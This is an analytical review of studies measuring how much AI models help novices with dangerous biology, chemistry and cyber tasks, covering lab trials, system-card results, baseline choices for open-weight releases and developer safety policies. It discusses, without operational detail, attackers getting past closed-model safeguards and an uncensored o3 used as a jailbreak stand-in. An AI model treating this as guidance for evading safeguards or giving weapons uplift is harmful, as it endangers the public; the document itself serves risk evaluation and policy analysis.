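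| Producing the virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

(The success rates for measuring liquids and for the last three tasks follow from the published differences and ratios.)

The main result depends on the nine people who completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. Every interval in the table is consistent with no effect. Growing cells came closest to a clear difference. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 40. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one such result is less surprising.

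Hong and colleagues found more signs of help when they looked beyond final success. People with models finished growing cells about six days sooner on average. When the last four tasks were divided into 22 steps, people with models were more likely to have completed 21 of the steps than people without them. These 21 results are not independent, since someone who is ahead at one step tends to be ahead at the next. The pattern still suggests that models helped people get started and get further.

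After the planned analysis, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any improvement is 85.5%. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful part because, if the pooling is sound, it implies that models of mid-2025 were unlikely to multiply novices' success on such tasks by more than about 2.6.

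### What the laboratory trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues planned for much higher success rates, assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions overestimated how well novices would do on their own and how much the models would help them.

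Because only 6.6% of the control arm succeeded, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. So if a model had nearly doubled the number of novices who completed the core tasks, the trial would have missed the effect about two times in three. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

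The finding of "no significant difference" on the core tasks is therefore weak, because the data are consistent both with the model hindering novices and with it more than doubling the number who succeed.

### The same generation of models on computer-based tests

A study published in the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. The researchers, mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave biology novices eight sets of difficult questions and computer exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

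The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio. After adjustment, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the average score was 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. On a similar test about human pathogens, the average was 41.3% with models and 10.4% without.

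Assisted novices also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results, but the conditions were not equal. The experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas novices could spend up to an hour and a half on most of the question sets. The novices' higher scores therefore reflect both the AI and the extra time.

The novices often did worse than the models they were using. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, scoring 27.8% against the best model's 21.1%. However, a few participants had found some of those questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

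The design was also less strict than in the laboratory trial. Ten people without science backgrounds did all the written tests, alternating between working with and without models in a fixed order rather than a random one. Alternation accounts for differences in ability because each person's results with models are compared with their own results without them, but ten people are a small sample for a claim about novices in general. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the computer exercises, and the researchers assigned them at random.

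### Smaller and later trials

The first studies, in 2024, tested written planning with models that are now long out of date. RAND, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI's study of GPT-4, published the same year, also tested what people could find out and write down, and neither study included laboratory work.

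*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a very small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days. All had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. Three of the five with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. After second attempts, four people with the model had succeeded. The paper gives the total for the group without it as three, but the attempts it describes add up to two. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which makes both totals hard to interpret.

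Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should aim to describe how people get stuck and worry less about statistical significance. In an earlier set-up from their preparations, a model that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, which a success rate alone would not have revealed.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Amazon, reports a much larger study of an unreleased model. It had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another used only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. Experts rated the plans without knowing which group had produced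 them.

Gupta and colleagues called uplift *material* only if at least one rating improved by a tenth of its scale or more, the improvement was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new plans as well as revised ones. Only the radiological plans met all these conditions. In each of the four fields, however, experts judged that some of the assisted plans, from 19% to 69%, contained instructions of expert quality. If Amazon, the developer, had looked only at the quality of the instructions instead of comparing the plans with those of a control group, the model would have exceeded its limit in all four fields rather than one. Amazon then added safeguards and reported that the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

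Nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so some of the improvement in revised plans may come from having another day to think. Requiring new plans to improve as well gives some protection against this, because that comparison has a proper control group.

### What AI developers now test

Developers report smaller trials in *system cards*, the documents they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes asking biologists with doctorates to write a complete laboratory protocol for a challenging virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the protocol fail. The twelve people with the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, and nobody produced a complete protocol, but the group did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. The model averaged 4.0 in five runs on its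 own, so here too people added little or nothing to what it could do alone.

Two months later, the card for Claude Mythos 5 described a chemistry trial in which Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. It reports significant uplift, but with only three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad chemist can change the result considerably. In a biology trial for the same card, five teams worked with the model. In their own opinion, it gave them moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had at least one critical gap.

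People's opinions about whether AI helps are a poor substitute for a control arm. In the laboratory trial, participants without models became more confident over the weeks that AI would have helped them, while those with models became less confident that it was helping. Participants in both arms said YouTube was more helpful than any single model.

Another exercise for the Mythos 5 card compared teams using AI with an estimate of how long the work would take without it. In 16 hours, two-person teams designed a way to protect crops from an engineered disease, which expert graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams led by general biologists outscored all three teams led by specialists. When Anthropic repeated a similar exercise for the Claude Mythos 5.1 card (September 2026), the specialists did slightly better, and seven of nine participants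 thought the task impossible without the model. The estimates and the participants' views suggest a large effect, but neither exercise had a team that tried the task without AI. The Mythos 5.1 card also says that Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

Studies of hacking contests leave similar gaps. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 contestants who worked with an AI assistant during a live 24-hour competition while autonomous AI agents attempted the same challenges. This design compares people using AI with AI alone, so it doesn't measure uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice who used an AI tool on five challenges from an earlier contest, and compared the results with those of 29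 people who had competed in it. With only one person and no random assignment, the study can't separate the effect of the tool from that person's talent or months of preparation.

### Why the findings differ

The age of the models does not explain the gap between the results of the laboratory trial and the computer-based study. Both took place around mid-2025, and participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

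The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. Participants in the computer-based study had to give written answers, so they could get full marks on a question about cell culture by copying the model's response. Participants in the laboratory had to keep the cells alive, which takes steady hands, clean technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn these skills more easily from a demonstration than from text, which is consistent with YouTube's popularity in both arms.

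What the control arm receives can also remove the advantage. On one test in the computer-based study, a long virology exercise, people without models scored 58.2% and people with them 53.4%. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that the exercise was based on. They suspect that this turned a search for information into an exercise in reading, leaving less for a model to contribute. (They had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions on that test, so the result is less reliable than the others.)

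The low success rates in the laboratory also make an effect of AI harder to detect, because people had to complete a chain of tasks. If three tasks are independent and AI raises the chance of success at each from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three nearly doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%. That would be substantial help, but a trial with 153 people would probably miss it. A test that scores each answer separately produces many more results per participant, so it can detect smaller effects.

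Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, since a task that everyone can do leaves no room for improvement. But in the larger trial, almost nobody in either arm succeeded, which left very little to compare. Measuring progress step by step is a reasonable compromise, provided researchers do not count completing half the steps as half a success.

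Users also differ in how much help they can get from a model. When the laboratory novices asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies, errors that a beginner is unlikely to notice. Novices with models submitted their first requests for supplies sooner than the control arm, but got them right at about the same rate. Later cards describe the same difficulty with stronger models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to people with more expertise, and that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often. Some reviewers of Mythos Preview had thought it helped most where they knew least, but one of them warned that people may fail to spot mistakes outside their own field.

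In the laboratory trial, heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, though the interval was wide (odds ratio 1.39, from 0.71 to 2.73). Hong and colleagues think novices may need better training than four hours can provide.

Model generation matters most when applying these results to the present. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI averaged 27.7% in 2025, while Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on its own in September 2026. The laboratory estimate of 1.42 therefore describes earlier models. However, 2025 models already did well on such tests and still made little measurable difference in the laboratory, so a higher test score is not enough to show that the laboratory result would now be different.

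### What did the control group have?

People in an "internet only" control arm may still use AI, because search engines now show AI-generated summaries. If they read those summaries, the trial compares heavy AI use with light AI use.

Hong and colleagues enforced the strictest separation between the arms. The study supplied participants' laptops and phones, and firewalls on the devices and the network blocked all known language-model tools, including AI summaries in search results. The control arm could read discussion forums but not post on them, and no participant could use email or messaging. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control arm said they had occasionally used AI, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusion.

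Zhang and colleagues relied more on participants' cooperation. They told the control group to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. Their platform recorded every request to the models it hosted but could not detect a participant opening a chatbot elsewhere. They argue that most of the people taking the written tests had little reason to cheat because they were staff paid by the hour. Gupta and colleagues describe their control condition as internet access through a traditional search engine, which does not make clear whether participants could see AI summaries.

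Leaks of this kind usually make uplift look smaller than it is. If a share $c$ of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the treatment arm does, a true uplift of $u$ appears in the results as

$$(1 - c)\,u$$

In the laboratory trial, $c$ was at most about 5% if the survey answers were honest, so a true uplift of 10 points would have been measured as at least 9.5. If half of a control arm read AI summaries that were as useful as the full models, the same uplift would be measured as 5 points. Summaries are probably less useful than a long conversation with a model, so the measured uplift would fall by less than 5 points.

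An AI-free internet is also an artificial condition that researchers now have to create, and it resembles the internet of a few years ago. Anthropic states in its card for Mythos Preview that it measures uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. This is a pre-AI baseline, so it does not isolate what one new release adds to the models people already have.

Letting the control arm use an older model would measure that addition. The two effects add up:

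$$\text{new model over internet} = \text{older model over internet} + \text{new model over older model}$$

Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet, 25% with last year's model and 30% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 20 points against the internet but only 5 against last year's model. Detecting the smaller difference also takes a much larger trial, so a developer who compares successive models with a dozen people each will often find nothing, even if success rises steadily from one model to the next. (A developer could also choose the older model as the control because it makes the new one look harmless.)

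Anthropic's virology trial compared people using its new model with an internet-only group and with ten people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 critical failures and the new model's group averaged 4.3, an improvement of 2.3. But in a previous trial, people using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, which would make the improvement only 1.3. Opus 4.6 probably wasn't less helpful than Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours of work, and results for groups of ten vary a good deal by chance. With samples this small, the choice of older model can change the estimated improvement by nearly half.

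### From completing a task to causing a catastrophe

Even a perfect trial measures a change in people's success at a task. The probability of a catastrophe also depends on how many people try, and on what happens after they succeed. In the simplest case,

$$\text{expected catastrophes per year} = N \times s \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year, $s$ is the chance that one of them completes the task in the trial, and $r$ is the chance that completing it leads to a catastrophe. A trial estimates the change in $s$.

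If AI raises $s$ from 5% to 10%, the expected number of catastrophes doubles. How much risk that adds depends on $N$ and $r$, just as doubling a forecaster's estimate adds more risk if the estimate was already high. If access to AI also encourages twice as many people to try, the expected number quadruples.

Trials leave out much of what determines $r$. The novices in the laboratory trial had a working laboratory and the materials they needed, and they did the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment, combine the steps and avoid attention. Anthropic warns that even if a protocol scored perfectly, there would still be a large gap between writing it and carrying it out. It is especially hard to estimate how much a drop in critical failures changes the risk, because a protocol with two fails just as one with six does, unless the person using it can find and correct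 the mistakes.

Gupta and colleagues tried to cover the missing steps by asking experts how likely each plan was to succeed. For plans made with the model, the average estimated chance of delivering the weapon was 7% in the biological scenario and 23% in the radiological one. These estimates are informed guesses, because nobody can ethically test the plans, and they assume the person has already decided to attack.

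The people whom AI makes capable of serious harm may also be rare. Suppose a model enables one person in a hundred to do something they couldn't do before and gives the other 99 no useful help. The average success rate would rise by one percentage point, which none of these trials could have detected. But if a thousand people wanted to do serious harm, ten more of them would be able to do it.

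## Which baseline should a new model be compared with?

Anyone running an uplift trial must decide what the control group may use. A developer releasing a new model faces the same decision, with more comparisons to choose from. Suppose 32% of novices complete a dangerous task with the new model. The table shows this rate alongside six other success rates, all made up.

| Baseline | Success rate | Difference with the new model |
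|---|---|---|
| Today's internet without modern AI | 12% | +20 points |
| The tools of 2023 | 10% | +22 points |
| The developer's previous model | 27% | +5 points |
| The best open-weight model | 24% | +8 points |
| A competitor's closed model | 34% | −2 points |
| Human experts without AI | 70% | −38 points |

As in the earlier example of the yearly disaster risk, every figure in the last column is correct.

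### What each comparison can and can't show

Comparing a new model with a world without modern AI measures all the risk AI has added so far. Uplift trials recreate that world by blocking chatbots, while *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates it from historical rates, past incidents and expert review. This comparison doesn't show how little of the added risk one company may be able to prevent. If novices succeed 12% of the time without AI and 27% of the time with last year's model, cancelling the new model won't bring their success rate back to 12%.

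A fixed past date is a different baseline from today's internet without AI, because the world has changed since 2023 in ways unrelated to AI. Instructional videos may be better and laboratory supplies cheaper, which is why the table gives today's AI-free internet a slightly higher figure. Kamm's distinction between how things were beforehand and how they would otherwise be now applies here too. A fixed date has the practical advantage that later releases can't change it. However, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a developer who uses this baseline should specify whether the novice of 2023 has a chatbot.

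The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline to test, because the company has full access to both models and can run them under identical conditions. It suits the narrow question of whether an update needs safeguards that the last version did not. Williams and colleagues give the example of a 2024 evaluation by Britain's AI Safety Institute, which compared an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version. This kind of comparison assumes that the earlier version was acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sees some value in comparing a new model with other available models rather than with the web, but calls it a "slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on comparison with a developer's previous model.

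The best open-weight model represents what a determined person can already download and keep. Since nobody can recall a downloaded model, this baseline never falls. But comparing scores against it can hide practical obstacles. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. If a new model matched their scores but ran on a laptop, the comparison would show no difference, even though many more people could use the same abilities.

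A competitor's closed model is harder to use as a baseline because its safeguards matter as much as its abilities. The 34% in the table is an attacker's success rate if the competitor's model answers every question. If its filters cut a real attacker's success to 15%, then a new model without filters adds 17 points. An outsider usually can't tell which figure is right because companies keep some safeguards confidential and others don't show up in a model's behaviour, as Williams and colleagues note. They also point out that two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone, which a one-to-one comparison would miss.

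It is also unclear whether the baseline should include models that competitors are expected to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that including them might lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it assumes the others will.

A human baseline tests whether a model could replace a specialist. Even with the gap of 38 points, a model can be the best adviser a novice can get, because very few specialists would help a stranger plan an attack, while a model without safeguards would help anyone who asked.

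### The marginal risk framework of 2024

In early 2024, governments were deciding how to regulate open-weight models, and researchers were publishing accounts of the harm people could do with them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked what open models added to the dangers of closed models and older technology. The 25 authors included staff of Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, organisations that release or host open models. They adapted their framework from *threat modelling* in computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

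1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, by what method and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond this.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second and third steps stop an analyst from counting every misuse as added risk. For example, a model that repeats facts about pathogens from Wikipedia duplicates a risk that people already face, and a scam email has to get past the same spam filters whether a person or a model wrote it. But the same steps can also reveal weak defences. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, thought that AI-generated child sexual abuse material might overwhelm the police.

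Kapoor and colleagues checked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse: spear-phishing (scam messages tailored to the recipient), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven studies did not complete the analysis. Those on spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons offered nothing for step four, the evidence of added risk. These gaps mean that the studies could not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe, though Kapoor and colleagues say the gaps don't make the studies wrong.

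Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases of their own and reached opposite results. In the first, automated searching for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had tools for this, and so did defenders, who could also use AI to find and fix flaws first. Keeping a model closed would not obviously help, because a company would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a security tester's.

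The second was fake intimate images. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image generators still added considerable marginal risk, because users could adapt them to depict a particular person and then share the adapted model with people who had no technical skill. Some ran on a phone or laptop, so withdrawing them was not feasible, and plausible defences seemed hard to find.

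The framework does not determine whether a developer should release a model. It includes no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The analyst also has to choose the baseline. One option is the same model offered only through a company's website, which isolates the effect of publishing the weights. An analyst who uses this baseline has to check how well the website's safeguards work, because Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

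### How those claims have fared

The low estimate for software flaws has held up least well. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The estimate still looked reasonable in August 2025, when Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that none of the models they tested could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. By late September 2026, Anthropic was arguing that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Even so,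 the 2024 estimate was explicitly about the models of its time and is not a finding about open models in general.

On biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited the 2024 RAND and OpenAI trials, which found that models gave no significant advantage over the internet. In the mid-2025 trials, models gave a clear benefit on written questions but not in the laboratory, so it is no longer safe to assume that a model adds nothing just because the information is already online.

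Better safeguards in newer models can't change the facts behind the judgement about intimate images, because people still have the older image generators they downloaded.

Their complaint about missing evidence has held up best. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and other models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives part of the reason, which is that a model's effect after release depends heavily on circumstances. The missing evidence does not show that the marginal risk is small, and it may turn out to be large.

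### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Kapoor and colleagues let the analyst compare an open model with either older technology or existing AI models. By 2025, those two comparisons had begun to produce very different results, and Alaga and Chen gave them separate names in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025, also circulated as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*). A *pre-AI* baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a *post-AI* baseline includes the available models that do most to enable harm.

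A post-AI baseline uses the riskiest available models, not typical ones, so a single careless release can change it for everyone. In the table at the start of this section, the new model adds about 20 points to a pre-AI baseline. Its effect on a post-AI baseline ranges from −2 to +8 points, depending on whether an attacker can get full use of the competitor's closed model.

Alaga and Chen reviewed the safety frameworks of AI developers and found that they were inconsistent about which baseline they used. They worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines would let each model look safe on its own while the combined risk became unacceptable. They recommend that developers should

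- state whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline;
- be more open about the factors that contribute to risk;
- prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

The first recommendation takes almost no effort to follow, and a reader can't interpret a claim about marginal risk without it. The third is much more demanding because it requires an absolute standard. Developers can't act on it unless someone estimates the combined risk and decides how much is too much.

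The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped to fund the laboratory trial, describes a similar choice in a 2025 report on how its members set their thresholds. A *static* standard fixes the acceptable risk at one date and never adjusts it. This gives everyone a clear and consistent benchmark, but the Forum thinks it could hold back careful developers while others carry on with weaker safeguards. It also ignores changes in the threats, including changes unrelated to AI. A *marginal* assessment takes those changes into account by judging a model on what it adds to what is already possible. However, many small additions can build up, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep".

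The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies that a static standard would hold back, so it has a stake in the concern it raises about competition. It leaves the choice of baseline open, but mentions that developers could promise safeguards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to check. That would keep a company from falling behind the norm, but it would not help if the norm were too weak.

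The two baselines suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether a model needs strong safeguards at all should use the pre-AI figure, since it shows how much the model could help someone who starts without AI. The post-AI figure shows what would change if the developer withheld the model. A trial with two control groups can report both.

### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

Before releasing two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI considered two questions, which its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes. The first was whether someone could modify the larger model until it reached a threshold, "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second used a post-AI baseline and asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

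In biology, OpenAI counts a model as High if it can give novices meaningful "counterfactual uplift" towards creating known biological threats. This threshold contains a comparison, as Amazon's and Meta's do.

To answer both questions, Wallace and colleagues modified the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. They also used scores from human experts where they had them. The table shows how the modified model did on four biology tests.

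| Test | Against o3 | Against open rivals | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 | Close to the expert score |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference | Better |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Fixing experiments that went wrong | Worse | Clearly better | Worse |

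The verdict depends on the baseline. The model looks unremarkable against o3 and is usually level with or slightly ahead of its open rivals. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that on the first test, the best models, open and closed, came within five points of the estimate for human experts. Matching other models on such a test shows that the new model adds little, but any of them could still be harmful.

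In outside tests with SecureBio, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, it matched or fell below o3 on every test. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

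OpenAI modified only its own model, gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues admit that they underestimated what the other open models could do at worst. This strengthens their conclusion, because gpt-oss's real lead was probably smaller than the measured one. For the biology tests, however, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. If the public version's safeguards stop many attackers, a downloadable model of nearly the same ability adds more risk than this comparison suggests.

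METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the methods before the release. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to publish the weights, and METR had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. One that METR considered urgent was to publish clear criteria for High capability, including which human scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not reveal them.

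This makes the comparison with o3 less reassuring. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI treated its next major release, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Outsiders could see that gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but they couldn't see how close o3 was to the limit.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison has limits and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could reach High without a clear jump in any single release.

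### Two open releases in 2026

The same question came up again with stronger models when Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released the open-weight Inkling models in the summer of 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that it considers both the model and how ready the world is for it, then chooses the most open form of release that the evidence supports. This resembles the fifth step of the Kapoor framework. Society's defences become part of the baseline, so a model too dangerous to release this year might be acceptable once defenders have prepared.

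Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, the company cited dual-use risks and let selected security partners test the model first. It then opened access more widely through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their account describes these stages but gives no scores comparing GLM-5.3 with other models, so it is less informative than the gpt-oss study about what the release added.

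Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November, sets the amount of testing by comparing an open model with the best closed ones. A model that outperforms them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only lighter measures. This saves effort on weak models, but the best closed models keep improving. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts open models 6 to 12 months behind them. An ability that required an audit one year might need only a light check two years later, even if it were just as useful to an attacker. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by adding "red lines" that no model may cross and by advising developers to review the cumulative trend.

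The strength of Anthropic's objection to GLM-5.3 depends on whether the baseline is closed models with their safeguards or without them. *Media Monitor* reports that closed models are still more capable, but Anthropic screens requests to its own models and can shut down accounts. Neither is possible with a downloaded model. GLM-5.3 gave attackers little new if they can easily get around that screening, but a great deal if the screening works well. Settling this would require measuring how often the safeguards on closed models stop a competent attacker.

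In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes banning them. This test depends on a model's capabilities, regardless of what else is available, so it is closer to an absolute standard than the test in Z.ai's framework.

### Which humans?

Human baselines seem more stable than baselines set by other models, since people do not improve every few months. But a human baseline depends on who took the test and how the researchers combined their answers into a single score. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that human baselines must be much more rigorous and transparent before anyone can meaningfully compare people with AI, and they offer a checklist of what researchers should report.

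The expert scores in the gpt-oss study illustrate the problem, because "expert level" meant something different on each test:

| Test | What counted as the expert score |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80%, the score of the answers that experts most often chose |
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20%, an approximate figure |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54%, the 80th percentile of experts |
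| Fixing experiments that went wrong | The 80th percentile of 12 experts, who answered 52 questions |

A group's most common answer is often better than a typical member's answer, so the 80% in the first row may be higher than most of the experts' individual scores. In the last row, the 80th percentile of 12 people is roughly the third-best score, which one or two different recruits could have changed noticeably. If OpenAI had used the average instead, the baseline would almost certainly have been lower, and the same model score could have counted as "above expert" instead of "below expert".

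A high human score makes an AI system look safer in a test for dangerous abilities, but worse when a company wants to replace people with it. Driverless cars are the most familiar example of such a replacement.

In 2024, the driverless taxi company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with two human benchmarks. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment. These figures imply that the drivers of newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general. The choice of benchmark made little difference to Waymo because its lead was so large, but it could reverse the result for a company with a smaller lead. If that company's cars had 15% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, they would have about 6% more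 than the drivers of newer cars.

Driverless cars record even minor collisions, but people don't report all of theirs to the police, which can make driverless cars look worse by comparison. Suppose the police record 100 injury crashes by human drivers over some distance and miss another 50. A driverless fleet with 110 injury crashes over the same distance has 10% more than the police recorded for human drivers, but 27% fewer than human drivers actually had. The type of road also matters, because a taxi that works mainly in city streets meets more junctions and pedestrians per mile than a car on a motorway.

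The average injury rate for human drivers includes those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Self-driving cars with a lower rate will reduce injuries if they replace a typical mix of drivers, but may not if their passengers would otherwise have hired a sober professional.

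## How do company policies and laws write the comparison down?

A company policy or statute has to specify its baseline in a few words, such as "existing tools" or "2023-level online resources". The wording determines whether a competitor's release can make a dangerous model acceptable. This wording also changes often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July, so the date of each text matters.

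### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this structure. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. If even temporary measures fell short, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the model's weights if the danger was theft. Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable", but the promise did not depend on what competitors did.

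A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reasoning was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" in that case. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

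The footnote assumes the increase would be small and has no requirement to measure it. If the careless competitor had a weaker or more expensive model, lowering Anthropic's safeguards could add a good deal of risk. A forecast that a competitor would soon cross the threshold could also be enough for Anthropic to lower them, although *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had warned the year before against counting models competitors had not yet released.

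Elsewhere, version 2.2 used several other baselines:

- To judge whether a model could help novices to make weapons, Anthropic compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the novices had funding and up to a year.
- To judge help for state weapons programmes, it compared a team of entry-level PhD biologists using the model with a world-class, state-backed team.
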